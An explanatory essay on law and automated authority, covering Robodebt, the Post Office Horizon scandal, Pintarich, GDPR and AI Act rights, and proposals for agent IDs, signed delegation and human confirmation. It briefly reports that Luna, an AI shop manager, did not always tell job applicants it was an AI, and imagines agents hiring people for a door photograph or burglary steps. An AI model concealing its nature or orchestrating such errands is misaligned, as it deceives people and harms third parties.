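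Contesting a decision afterwards can work well for pay and jobs, because a platform can restore an account and pay lost wages. It works badly for injuries, because a courier who obeys and breaks his leg will still have been hurt even if he later proves that the instruction was unreasonable.

The clearest rights to refuse come from laws that apply equally to human bosses: the limits on the duty to obey, the rules on dangerous work and California's quota law. None of them lets an employee refuse an instruction merely because software produced it. That seems sensible as long as an employer is answerable for the instruction. If these laws did allow it, Luna's staff could ignore a good rota for which Andon Labs is answerable.

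Employees who doubt an AI manager's instruction often need someone who can change it. De Stefano describes these systems as disempowering human managers as well as workers. If a porter thinks the program's route is dangerous, a supervisor who can't change the route is little help. At Andon Market, a separate system alerts the company when Luna, the AI manager, breaks its rules, and staff can step in. A company that adopts an AI manager to save on supervisors has less reason to pay for such oversight.

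Even a clear right to refuse can be hard to use. Under the federal safety statute, an American worker punished for refusing dangerous work normally has 30 days to complain to the Labor Department, which then decides whether to sue on his behalf. He generally can't bring that claim himself. He may have no wages while he waits, so a porter who depends on each week's pay may drive past the leaning rack even though the law would have let him stop.

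## Automated demands from the state and large institutions

People can't opt out of the tax system the way an employee who dislikes having an AI manager can look for another job. Tax offices, benefit agencies and large companies send out many computer-generated letters, many of which give a sum, a deadline and a threat of legal action. On the delegated view, such a letter creates a duty only if someone with the power to demand the money has used that power. The recipient can't tell from the letterhead whether this has happened, and in one Australian case the official who sent the letter hadn't read it.

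### The letter to Joseph Pintarich

Joseph Pintarich had filed four years of tax returns late, and in November 2014 the Australian Taxation Office told him he owed A$1,156,787.72, about $821,000 in tax and $335,000 in interest. His accountant asked the office to waive the interest, and the request went to an official called Celantano, who spoke to both men. Celantano then keyed details into a template, and a computer system generated a letter in the name of the Deputy Commissioner. According to the letter, the office would accept a "payout figure" of $839,115.43, which already included interest, if he paid by 30 January 2015. Pintarich showed the letter to his bank, borrowed the money and paid on time. Months later the office refused to waive the interest and told him the letter had gone out in error.

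Celantano testified that he couldn't explain how the sentence about interest had got into the letter. He said he had decided nothing about the waiver because he believed, wrongly, that he had no power to waive so much. In the Federal Court of Australia's *Pintarich v Deputy Commissioner of Taxation* (2018), all three appeal judges read the letter as Pintarich had, as an agreement to settle the whole debt. But two of them ruled against him because they held that a decision to waive interest requires someone to reach a conclusion in his mind and then express it, and nobody had reached one.

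Justice Kerr dissented. He would have asked whether Celantano was acting within the office's normal practices and whether the public would take the letter for a decision. A tax demand from a dog catcher would fail this test. But Celantano was responsible for deciding Pintarich's request, had the legal power to grant it, and had deliberately caused the letter to be sent. Kerr compared the letter to a court order, which is still an order even if it doesn't express what the judge intended. He also thought the majority's idea of a decision was becoming outdated, because some Australian statutes already let a computer program make decisions that count as an agency's own.

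The majority accepted that the result might seem unfair but thought such cases would be rare. Kerr doubted they would be rare, and pointed out that the bank had also relied on the letter. In October 2018, the High Court refused to hear a further appeal (The Tax Institute, 2018). Pintarich had tried to add arguments based on contract and on his reliance on the letter, but too late, so the case leaves open whether someone in his position could win on those grounds.

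### What this means for someone told to pay

Pintarich's letter offered him a concession, but the same reasoning could apply to a demand. Suppose a benefit agency's computer sends a woman a letter telling her to repay $2,000, and no official has looked at her file. Under the majority's test, nobody has decided that she must repay.

This helps her less than one might expect. Many debts arise directly from a statute, so she may owe the money even if no one made a decision. A legislature can also provide that a computer's output counts as a decision. The Australian statute that lets people demand reasons and ask a federal court for review mostly covers decisions, so without one she may have nothing to challenge under it. She could still ask a court to declare that she owes nothing, but that is a harder way to question the demand. On Kerr's view, the demand would be a decision, so she couldn't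 simply ignore it, but she could demand reasons and have it reviewed.

The majority's test also favours the agency. Only the agency knows what its officials were thinking, so it could keep to the letters that suit it and disown the others. Pintarich had been careful. He had asked for the terms in writing so that he could borrow against them, and the right office answered his request in writing. Almost the only further check he could have made was to ask whether Celantano had read the letter.

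Kerr's view fits better with the idea that authority can pass through a machine. The tax office created the templates, put the Deputy Commissioner's name on them and let officials send the resulting letters unread. It had adopted the results in advance, much as a supervisor does when she tells porters to follow their screens. A software error could then cost the public a lot of money, but Kerr's test partly meets this objection because it protects only recipients who had no warning that something was wrong. Someone who owed a million dollars and got a letter asking for ten dollars would have had that warning.

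### Robodebt

From 2015 to 2019 Australia's Department of Human Services used a computer system to demand money from people who had received welfare benefits, in a scheme that became known as Robodebt. The Daily Aus' *‘Crude and cruel’* explains that the system compared the fortnightly income people had reported with the annual income on their tax records. If the comparison suggested an overpayment, the department sent a debt notice.

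The fault lay in a step called income averaging. Benefits depended on what a person earned in each fortnight, but the tax records gave only a total for a longer period, usually the year. The system divided this total evenly, as if the person had earned the same amount every fortnight. Suppose a student earns nothing for 16 fortnights while receiving a benefit, then leaves the benefit and earns $2,600 a fortnight for the remaining ten. Her annual income is $26,000, which averages $1,000 a fortnight. If the benefit falls by 50 cents for every dollar earned above $300 a fortnight (a rule invented for this example), the system calculates that she was overpaid $350 in each of the 16 fortnights. This produces a debt of $5,600, although she reported her income correctly and owes nothing.

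An expert witness to the later inquiry pointed out in The Conversation that students were especially likely to have uneven earnings, because the tax year and the academic year don't coincide. People with irregular work had the same problem, and they are the people most likely to need benefits now and then.

Before Robodebt, department staff investigated discrepancies themselves and could ask employers for records. Under the scheme, the department told recipients to explain the discrepancy, and used the average if they didn't reply or couldn't find their payslips. APRA's *Robodebt Royal Commission* (2024) notes that the scheme covered payments going back to the 2010–11 financial year, so someone might need a payslip from a café that had closed years before. By law, the government had to have evidence that a person owed the money. An average wasn't evidence of what anyone had earned in a particular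 fortnight, so the scheme in effect shifted the burden of proof to recipients.

The department wrongfully recovered more than $750 million from 381,000 people, according to InQueensland (2023). The government had expected to save $4.7 billion. It saved $406 million and spent about $971 million on the scheme.

The Royal Commission led by Catherine Holmes found that in 2014, before the scheme began, staff at the Department of Social Services, which was responsible for the legislation, had advised that averaging was inconsistent with it. The 2015 cabinet proposal nevertheless indicated that no new legislation was needed. In 2017 Colleen Taylor, a compliance officer who could see that the debts were wrong, took her concerns to the head of her department, but the averaging continued. In 2018 an outside law firm drafted advice that averaging was unlawful. The department never asked the firm to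 finish it, so officials could treat the question as unsettled.

People outside the department also had doubts. Members of an administrative tribunal ruled in several cases that an average could not prove a debt. The government didn't appeal, and since the tribunal didn't publish rulings at that level, other recipients never heard of them. The Ombudsman investigated in 2017, but the commission found that officials had misled him. In the preface to her report, reprinted in the Tasmanian Times' *Report* (2023), Holmes remarks on how little interest there seemed to be in whether the scheme was legal.

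It is normally good advice to refer a doubtful instruction to someone who can cancel it. Here, the people who could cancel it had promised savings to ministers and had strong reasons not to hear that the savings were unlawful. The department could also correct one person's debt without changing the method, so even a successful complaint protected only the person who made it. And because the legal advice was unfinished, officials could avoid knowing what they had good reason to suspect.

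The scheme's central method ended after recipients sued. In November 2019, in a case brought by Deanna Amato, the government conceded in the Federal Court that her debt was invalid. According to the record of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme, the government stopped raising debts from averages alone that same month, and in 2020 it settled a class action and reduced the debts based on averaging to zero. The court could do what the tribunal and the Ombudsman had not because it made the government either defend the method in public or give it up. In *Final report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme*, Albanese quotes the commission's verdict that people "were traumatised on the off-chance they might owe money".

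### The Post Office and the presumption that computers work

Robodebt's software worked as intended but used the wrong method, whereas the British Post Office's accounting system, Horizon, was itself faulty. The Post Office began installing Horizon in 1999 in its branches, many of which were run by self-employed subpostmasters. Their contracts made them liable for some losses, but the Post Office generally held them responsible for any shortfall Horizon showed. Subpostmasters had to confirm their branch's accounts to keep trading. Those who couldn't cover a shortfall and confirmed cash that wasn't there risked being charged with false accounting.

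Between 1999 and 2015, courts convicted more than 900 subpostmasters of theft, fraud and false accounting on evidence from Horizon, according to the Law Gazette. Parliament overturned around 900 convictions in 2024.

Until 2000, a prosecutor in England and Wales who relied on a computer record had to show that the computer had been working properly. The Law Gazette reports that the Post Office complained that prosecutions might fail on this technical requirement, and in 1997 the Law Commission recommended repealing it. Since the repeal, courts have presumed that a computer was working correctly unless there is evidence to the contrary. *The legal rule that computers are presumed to be operating correctly*, published on Bentham's Gaze, describes how hard this makes it to dispute such evidence. A subpostmaster might know that he hadn't taken any money, but the Post Office and its supplier had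 the error logs he could have used to challenge the computer record.

The legal presumption that computers are reliable may have done less damage by itself than critics suggest. Post Office Scandal's *Proposed amendment to legal presumption about the reliability of computers*, by a writer who has followed the affair for years, says that to the best of his knowledge nobody ever quoted the presumption in a subpostmaster's case. Judges and defence lawyers may have trusted the figures anyway. But under the old rule the Post Office would have had to produce some evidence that Horizon worked, and looking for it might have uncovered the faults.

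A computer can also work correctly nearly all the time and still be wrong in most of the cases that reach a court. Suppose, with invented figures, that 10,000 branches balance their accounts every week and that the software creates a false shortfall once in every 20,000 balances, or 26 times a year. If ten subpostmasters a year steal, the software causes 26 of the 36 suspicious shortfalls, or about 72%. A court that hears only that the system is 99.995% accurate may convict the subpostmaster in all 36 cases.

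The UK government accepted in *Use of computer evidence in court to be interrogated* that Horizon showed the presumption to be flawed, and in January 2025 it opened a call for evidence about changing it. In March 2026 Baroness Chakrabarti proposed an amendment in the House of Lords to remove the presumption. She withdrew it after the minister indicated a preference for dealing with the problem through procedural rules, according to Parallel Parliament's *Victims and Courts Bill Debate* (2026). The Criminal Procedure Rule Committee, which writes those rules, approved a draft for consultation with the interested peers, according to its *1 May 2026 minutes* (2026). But the draft was meant to make parties comply with existing statutes on hearsay, and the committee warned of severe consequences if someone had to prove in every case that a computer worked. The committee's *The Criminal Procedure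 (Amendment) (No. 2) Rules 2026* (2026), most of which took effect on 5 October, left the rules on hearsay unchanged.

Criminal courts in England and Wales still presume that computers work. The position is less clear in civil cases, which include most claims for debt. Mayer Brown (2025) says no such presumption ever replaced the old rule in civil cases, but Bentham's Gaze describes the presumption as relevant to payment disputes too.

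The committee's worry is reasonable, since almost every prosecution now involves a phone record or a bank statement. But Lord Arbuthnot, who has long campaigned for the subpostmasters, told the Lords that France, Germany and India are stricter about computer evidence and that their criminal courts still function. One compromise would require proof only when someone disputes the record, and make whoever controls the system disclose its known faults. That would answer Baroness Kidron's question in the same debate about how a person could challenge a glitch without access to the system that produced it.

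The Post Office is still contesting three appeals against convictions based on software older than Horizon, according to Computer Weekly's *Post Office chair defends ‘inappropriate and harmful’ position on Capture appeals*, although its chairman has told MPs that legislation should overturn such convictions. One of the three people convicted has died.

### European rights to a human decision and an explanation

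Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, gives people a right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The majority in Pintarich found that no decision had been made because nobody had thought about the waiver. Article 22 is based on the opposite assumption that a computer can produce a decision with no person involved, and it protects people for that reason.

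The right does not apply if a decision is necessary for a contract, if the person has explicitly consented to it, or if EU or national law authorises it with suitable safeguards. In the first two cases, the person can still insist on human review, give their side and contest the decision. The third exception matters most for demands from the state, because a government can pass a law authorising its own automated decisions.

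An organisation may not escape Article 22 just by having a person approve the computer's decisions. The Amsterdam court in the Uber drivers' case required more than symbolic human involvement. In 2023 the EU's Court of Justice went further in a case about SCHUFA, a German credit agency. It held that calculating a credit score is itself an automated decision if a lender relies heavily on the score to decide whether to lend. In 2025 the same court ruled in the case of an Austrian customer who was refused a phone contract costing ten euros a month after an automated credit check. It held that she was entitled to an intelligible explanation of how the check had used her data, and that a complicated formula would not be enough.

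The EU's AI Act adds duties for AI systems that it classes as high-risk, including those that public authorities use to grant, reduce or reclaim essential benefits. Under Article 14, suppliers must design such a system so that the people overseeing it can understand its limits, stay alert to automation bias, disregard or reverse its output, and stop it. Article 26 requires the organisation that uses the system to assign this oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. That support should include time, since an official who has six seconds for each case can't properly check the system's output. If a decision significantly affects a person and she thinks it has harmed her health, safety or fundamental rights, Article 86 lets her demand a clear explanation of the system's role in the decision and of the decision's main elements.

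People can't yet rely on most of this. An amending law that took effect in July 2026 postponed the duties for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027 for uses such as benefits and employment, and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products such as machinery. People will probably have to wait for the right in Article 86 too. It is in a different chapter from those duties, but it applies only to high-risk systems, and the law also postponed the rules that determine which systems are high-risk.

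Even then, the AI Act might not cover a scheme like Robodebt. It defines AI as a system that infers how to generate its outputs, and it isn't meant to cover software that only follows rules written by people. Robodebt divided a year's income by 26, which is arithmetic, and Horizon was an accounting program. The GDPR has no such limit, so a European who received a demand from either kind of system would do better to start with Article 22.

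### Albania's AI minister

In September 2025 Albania's prime minister, Edi Rama, presented an AI system called Diella as the minister for public procurement and promised that it would make tenders free of corruption. Diella had started that year as a virtual assistant that helped people get official documents on the government's website.

Diella's title of minister has little legal effect. Albania's constitution allows only people eligible for parliament to be ministers, which means citizens with the right to vote. The president's decree on the new government made Rama responsible for setting up and running Diella, so he answers to parliament for the system. Diella is therefore less of an example of Arendt's rule by nobody than the title suggests. Under ordinary procurement law, officials of the purchasing public body still sign the contract, and a company that loses a tender can challenge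 the award.

Rama can't examine every tender, so much depends on the people who build and configure the system. Albania's national agency for information technology developed Diella. In December 2025 a court placed the agency's director and her deputy under house arrest while prosecutors investigated alleged tender-rigging. The allegations may prove unfounded, but they show why a bidder should care more about who can change the software's settings than about whether it can take a bribe.

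### What to demand before complying

An official told by a manager to send or enforce computer-generated demands should first ask for the legal basis in writing, as finished advice and not a draft. He should also ask what evidence exists against each person apart from the program's output, and who can stop a letter that looks wrong. Australian public servants only have to follow lawful and reasonable directions, so an official doesn't have to send a demand with no legal basis. But he will rarely be certain that a demand has no legal basis, and a manager may punish him for guessing wrong. If his superiors won't answer, he can at least keep a record, decline to certify a debt he hasn't checked, and take the matter to an outside body. He should send that body the documents themselves, because the Ombudsman who investigated Robodebt relied too much on what the departments told him.

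A citizen who receives a demand should first confirm, using contact details she already had, that the agency sent it. She can then ask which law and figures the demand is based on and whether a person made the decision. She should also ask how to dispute it and whether the agency will stop collecting while she does. Depending on the country, she may not have a legal right to all of these answers, and a poor reply doesn't cancel the debt. If she ignores the letter, she may have to pay penalties or lose her right to appeal. It is usually safer to dispute the demand in writing before the deadline and pay any part she agrees she owes.

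If the letter offers her a concession, she should ask a named official to confirm that he has read the letter and has the power to grant the concession, before she borrows money because of it. If an agency asks for her payslips from 2011, she can fairly first ask it to show why it thinks her benefit was wrong in any particular fortnight of that year.

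## Proposals for new rules

People may have no right to an answer when they ask a benefit agency to justify a demand, or ask who wrote a work instruction on their screen. Lawyers, engineers and legislators have suggested several ways to protect them. Every instruction could name a person who is responsible for it, or at least disclose that an AI sent it. People could have a right to wait for a human to confirm an instruction before they follow it. The AI system itself could be legally liable and pay damages from its own funds or an insurance policy. The public could also approve systems that direct people before anyone uses them.

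Three cases show how much each proposal would help. In one, a program sends the porter's forklift down an aisle where a loaded rack is leaning over. In another, an agent with no traceable owner offers an errand worker £40 to photograph a stranger's front door. In the third, a benefit agency's computer tells a woman to repay $2,000.

### A named person behind every instruction

The human-of-record that Adam Schiavi proposed in Undark is one part of a scheme he calls authorized agency. Each agent would also have an "authority envelope", which sets out what it may do, to whom, with what data, and when it must stop or ask its owner. Permission to "use email" would be too vague, but permission to send appointment reminders to existing customers might be specific enough. The human-of-record would have "interrupt authority", the power to switch the agent off without arguing with it or being punished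 by an institution. An "answerability chain" would let people trace the agent's actions back to that person.

Anyone can type a name at the bottom of a message, so the scheme needs a way to prove the connection. *IDs for AI Systems* (Chan, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) proposes an identifier for each instance of an AI system, which is roughly one user's chat session. Just as an aircraft's tail number leads to its maintenance history, an ID could lead to the company running the system, to earlier incidents, and to the IDs of any agents that created that instance. In one of the paper's examples, a user's agent starts several other agents that make scam phone calls, and the police follow the links back to the user.

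An ID identifies an agent but doesn't by itself show what anyone authorised it to do. South, Marro and colleagues (2025), in *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents*, add that part by extending the technology behind "sign in with Google" buttons. If a landlord's agent contacted a locksmith, their method would work roughly like this:

1. The landlord logs in with an identity provider, which issues a signed record of who she is.
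2. She registers her agent with the provider. The agent gets its own record, with a unique identifier and perhaps a list of its limitations.
3. She creates a third record, called a delegation token. It contains a digital fingerprint of each of the other two, the limits of the agent's task ("arrange repairs to flats 1 to 20, at most £300 a job") and an expiry date. She signs it with a secret key.
4. The agent sends these records to the locksmith along with its instruction.
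5. The locksmith's app checks the signatures and fingerprints, makes sure that the landlord hasn't cancelled the token, and compares the job with the limits.

Only someone with the secret key can produce the landlord's signature, but anyone can check it with the matching public key. If somebody changes £300 to £3,000, the check fails.

The checks show that someone with the landlord's key authorised this agent within those limits, but not that the agent wrote this message. A fraudster could copy the records and attach them to his own message, so each instruction needs a signature too. Google's protocol for payments by AI agents similarly ties a user's signed permission to the contents of the transaction, according to *Provable Authority* (2026). The paper proposes a stricter system that would check an agent against the same record of authority that a company keeps for its human staff. It would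 also count each payment towards a total limit before releasing any money, so an agent couldn't get round a £2,800 threshold by making sixteen payments of £2,500.

A valid signature does not show that the landlord had the right to give the order, since it looks the same whether or not a court has approved the eviction. The person named may also have no real control, or may have lent or lost the ID. The information attached to an ID can also be wrong. Chan and colleagues point out that, as of April 2024, OpenAI had released new versions of GPT-4 without updating the safety document it had published for the original.

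Tasks are also hard to define precisely enough for software to check. South and colleagues recommend relying mainly on limits to resources, such as files and accounts, because ordinary software can reliably stop an agent from opening a folder. They think descriptions of tasks in everyday language are too ambiguous to rely on alone. But an instruction to a person nearly always sets a task. The locksmith's app can check that £90 is less than £300, but not whether a new lock on flat 12 is a repair or a way to shut a family out.

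Authority is also hard to trace through a long chain of agents. If a landlord's agent hires a letting firm's agent, which hires another agent to find a locksmith, each should pass on no more authority than it received. But *AI Identity* (2026) reported in April that no standard ready for everyday use lets everyone in such a chain trace the authority back to the landlord.

The most serious objection to this approach is that dishonest people won't sign up. Chan and colleagues accept that users who run agents on their own computers could avoid IDs. But they note that secure web connections, marked "https", became normal without any central authority enforcing them, partly because browsers warned people about sites that lacked them. An errand marketplace could similarly refuse unsigned listings. For now, Chan and colleagues recommend only limited experiments, mainly where agents handle money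 or contact people.

No general law requires a human-of-record or a signed delegation. Companies have voluntarily adopted parts of the idea for payments. Besides Google's protocol, *Provable Authority* lists one from OpenAI and Stripe for checkout by agents and one from Visa that identifies agents to shops.

### Telling people that the sender is an AI

Disclosure is the only one of these proposals that a major jurisdiction has turned into a general legal duty. Article 50 of the EU's AI Act requires companies that provide AI systems for direct interaction with people to design them so that people know they are dealing with an AI, unless this is obvious. The European Commission's *Transparency obligations under Article 50 of the AI Act* gives 2 August 2026 as the date this duty took effect. For older systems, only the separate duty to put machine-readable marks on AI-generated content started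 later, on 2 December. Fines can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover.

The European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026) add that an agent must disclose the person on whose behalf it acts. That name is much more useful to a locksmith than the words "I am an AI". But the guidelines aren't binding, and Conventus Law notes that the AI Act never uses the word "agent". The Commission considered but decided against adding rules on agents when the EU amended the Act this year. A court could therefore hold that Article 50 doesn't require an agent to name anyone.

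The duty also applies only to systems capable of a genuine two-way exchange. The guidelines exclude simple rule-based replies and tools that plan a route in a single step. Article 50 therefore covers an AI manager that chats with staff, but may not cover the porter's forklift program. Luna, the agent that runs the shop in San Francisco, didn't always tell job applicants that it was an AI. A company whose agent interviewed people that way in the EU would now probably be breaking the law.

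Someone who runs an agent anonymously may not care about the law. Mondaq's *Article 50 EU AI Act* (2026), which discusses a draft of the guidelines, explains that free and open-source systems are not exempt, and that a provider keeps its duties even if the user's purpose is private. But a person who modifies an agent to hide what it is can't be fined until somebody finds him.

A more basic objection is that knowing an AI sent a message doesn't tell the recipient whether to obey it. In the experiments with AI supervisors, people gave less weight to both helpful and harmful instructions, so a label could lead staff to neglect a good safety instruction. And if honest senders label their AI messages, people may start to assume that unlabelled ones came from a human.

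### A right to wait for a person

The law could let anyone who receives an instruction from an AI system wait until a person confirms it, and forbid any penalty for waiting. A supervisor who confirmed the instruction would be accountable for it, and the recipient could ignore an instruction that nobody confirmed.

Proposals so far have been narrower or vaguer than this. The Biden administration's 2022 Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights suggested that people should be able to opt out of automated systems in favour of a person where appropriate, but it was never binding. *Regulating for AI Legitimacy* (Abiri, 2026) argues that the law should guarantee people a "second look", with an impartial review and a remedy that corrects the rule as well as the individual result. Like the EU's rights to human review, this mostly applies after a system has made a decision, which is too late for the courier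 in the storm. No country appears to have enacted a general right to confirmation beforehand.

Such a right could overwhelm the people who must confirm instructions. Suppose 300 porters each receive 80 instructions a day, or 24,000 in all. If they query 1% of them and each query takes two minutes to answer, the answers take eight hours, or one supervisor's shift. If they query 5%, the warehouse needs five supervisors. Because porters lose nothing by waiting, they have little reason to limit their queries and could use the right to slow down work they simply dislike.

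The law could apply the right only to instructions that are dangerous, hard to undo or likely to harm someone else, and exclude emergencies. It would also have to define "penalty" broadly enough to include pay that a porter loses while he waits, and shifts he loses because the scheduling program's data link asking questions with moving fewer boxes. To prevent the loss of shifts, the employer would have to keep queries out of the data the program uses to assign work, and show that it had done so.

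### Making the machine answer for itself

In 2017 the European Parliament asked the Commission to consider making the most sophisticated robots "electronic persons", responsible for repairing damage they cause. The Commission never proposed such a law. As a legal person, an agent could own property, and someone it harmed could sue it. Christian List proposes requiring assets or insurance for AI systems in high-stakes settings. This has a similar purpose, but the insurance doesn't depend on personhood. Most countries, for example, require a car's owner or driver to insure it, though the car isn't a legal person.

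Suppose a company sets up its scheduling agent as a legal person with £5,000 of its own, and the agent's instructions cause the porter an injury that costs him £60,000. If the company isn't liable for the agent's debts, he recovers £5,000 and the company keeps whatever the agent earned for it. With insurance that covers up to £1 million, he could recover the full amount, and the insurer might charge more for agents that had hurt people before. But insurance wouldn't give him anyone to question, and insurers generally won't cover a crime that the policyholder planned.

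Schiavi objects to personhood because it would allow what he calls "responsibility laundering", in which people could blame the agent for what they had set it up to do. The Ooki DAO case shows how a court can respond when people try something like this. A DAO, or decentralised autonomous organisation, is a group that makes decisions by votes among holders of digital tokens. In 2022 the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), a US regulator, sued Ooki DAO for operating an illegal trading platform that a company called bZeroX had previously run. According to the regulator, bZeroX's founders had created the DAO to avoid legal accountability (CFTC, 2023).

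The DAO had no directors to receive the court papers, so the regulator posted them in the DAO's online forum and help chat box. The judge, Orrick (2022), also ordered the regulator to serve the founders as token holders. Eight days later, according to Morgan Lewis' *Court OKs CFTC's Service of Process Through Online Forum, Chat Box* (2022), he ruled that the regulator had served the papers properly. The DAO never defended itself. In June 2023 Orrick entered a default judgment and held that the DAO was a "person" under the relevant statute. He imposed a penalty of $643,542 and ordered web-hosting and domain-name companies to take its site down.

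Hunton's *CFTC Wins Default Judgment Against Ooki DAO* explains that "person" in the statute covers associations as well as individuals, and that the court treated the DAO as an unincorporated association. The regulator argued, in a passage quoted in Ifrah Law's *CFTC Wins Suit Against DAO With Potential Broad Implications for DAO Ecosystem*, that people joined this association by voting with their tokens. In a separate order, it found the founders personally liable as members. The case is a fairly weak precedent for finding the people behind code, because nobody argued the other side, and it doesn't help with an agent whose owner has died, because there are no members to find. The order against the hosting companies is more useful there, since a court could have the agent shut down without finding its owner. A shutdown would not compensate anyone, and neither did the penalty, which is payable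 to the government.

Some American states have ruled out AI personhood. The Regulatory Review's *Legislating AI Consciousness Without an Exit* (2026) lists laws in Idaho, North Dakota and Utah, a bill that Oklahoma's House passed by 94 votes to 2, and bills pending in five other states as of late June. The Oklahoma bill's sponsor, Cody Maynard, said that AI shouldn't have "any more rights than a hammer would", according to SAN's *States rush to deny AI personhood amid growing fight*. The Regulatory Review calls such laws premature and says they close the question permanently. The second claim seems too strong, because a legislature can repeal its own laws.

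Bills in Ohio and Missouri would also bar AI from management posts. The Ohio Legislative Service Commission and the Missouri House of Representatives both list "officer, director, manager" among the roles that an AI system could not hold. It isn't clear that this would stop a company from letting an agent like Luna run a shop, because in company law "manager" can mean the person who runs a limited liability company rather than whoever sets the rota. An employer could also call the agent a scheduling tool.

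### Approval by the public

None of these measures would give a company the right to build a system that governs millions of people. *Public Constitutional AI* (Abiri, 2024) builds on Anthropic's method of training models on a written list of principles, known as a constitution, but proposes that the principles come from the public. Citizens of a jurisdiction would help to draft them through hearings, assemblies and online consultations, and developers would have to train every leading model used there on the result. Abiri calls this a thought experiment, partly because it assumes that the training works as its developers claim.

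Abiri's later paper describes legitimacy as a widespread belief, among the people subject to a power, that it is exercised rightfully. He uses social media as a warning, because the platforms gave people far more ways to speak and organise, yet many users still asked why a few companies should set the rules. On this definition, public participation could increase a system's de facto authority without giving it any practical authority, since people can believe that a power is rightful when it isn't. Participation could also give the system practical authority, if citizens have the right to make such rules and actually made them.

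But general principles don't authorise particular instructions. A public constitution might require AI systems to protect people's safety, but it wouldn't specify who may send the porter into aisle 4, and he still couldn't see why the program had chosen that route. Abiri accepts that published principles do little to explain individual decisions. A model sold in forty countries might also need a separate constitution for each.

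No jurisdiction requires developers to train models on a constitution that the public helped to write. Parliaments can already pass ordinary laws that authorise public agencies to use software for particular purposes, which is probably the more practical route for tax and benefits.

### The aisle, the photograph and the letter

| Proposal | Unsafe aisle | Photograph of a front door | Demand for $2,000 |
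|---|---|---|---|
| Named person | Gives the porter someone who can stop the program | Gives the police a lead, if the ID is genuine | Can show that the letter is genuine, but not that the debt is |
| AI notice | Tells him what he already knows | An anonymous sender can leave it out | Often doesn't apply |
| Right to human confirmation | Lets him wait somewhere safe | Helps only after he has accepted the job | Stops collection until an official has checked |
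| Assets or insurance | Adds to workers' compensation at most | May compensate the victim | Adds little, since the agency can pay |
| Public approval | Can ban some dangerous instructions in advance | Can make some models refuse to plan the crime | Can expose an unlawful method early |

The right to wait would help the porter most. Existing American law protects him only if the danger is serious and immediate, but under this right he could ask for confirmation without proving either. If the supervisor confirms the route without looking at the rack, however, the porter has only the narrower right to refuse dangerous work. Schiavi's interrupt authority would help here because the person who confirms needs the power to change the route.

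The errand worker can already turn down the photograph job, so a right to refuse would help him little unless the marketplace punishes workers for cancelling accepted jobs. Signed listings would help him more. If an agent spread the steps of a burglary across three marketplaces, none of them would see the whole plan, but an investigator could connect the jobs if all three recorded IDs that led back to the same agent. The worker would have even more reason to insist on a signature if courts held hired people strictly liable.

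A right to human confirmation might have helped the victims of Robodebt. A signature would not have, because the letters really did come from the Australian government. If half of the 381,000 people from whom the department wrongfully took money had demanded confirmation, and each check had taken an official an hour, the checks would have taken about 190,000 hours, or roughly a year's work for 115 officials. That is not much for a scheme that cost A$971 million. But an official who repeated the income averaging would have confirmed every false debt, so the right would have to include evidence of what the person earned in each fortnight. If the department had needed parliament's approval for the averaging method, it would also have been harder to suppress the internal advice that the method was inconsistent with the law.

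### Where the proposals conflict

Giving agents legal personhood would make it harder to name a responsible human. If the law treats the forklift program as the party at fault, the company can tell the porter to take his complaint to the program. Compulsory insurance in the company's name avoids this and would fit better with laws against AI personhood. An earlier Missouri bill, described in Fox News' *Ohio lawmaker proposes comprehensive ban*, would have stopped AI systems from owning property. Under that bill, an agent could not have held its own compensation fund, but the company could still have bought a policy.

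Publishing the name of every principal would put some people in danger. A woman hiding from her former husband may want an agent to order a new lock for her without revealing who she is. Chan and colleagues suggest that some details in an ID should be visible only to the authorities, so a marketplace could keep her name and release it to the police if necessary. The locksmith would then have to start work without knowing who he was working for, which would not meet Schiavi's requirement of a publicly named person.

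A right to confirmation can also leave a named person accountable for instructions she never considered. South and colleagues warn of "prompt fatigue", in which users who get too many requests for approval grant them without proper review. The law could cap how many instructions one person may confirm in an hour, much as it limits how long pilots may fly. Companies would then have to hire more supervisors or send fewer doubtful instructions.

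Public approval conflicts with the right to wait when a regulator has decided that people should obey a machine at once, as pilots must obey TCAS. The right would need an exception for such systems, but every agency that wanted to avoid the cost of human checks would then ask for the same exception. The GDPR's exception for automated decisions that a government authorises already comes close to this. Regulators could keep the exception narrow by granting it only when there is no time to ask anyone. It would then cover a pilot who may have half a minute to act, but not a benefit agency seeking $2,000, which can wait a week for an official to read the file.
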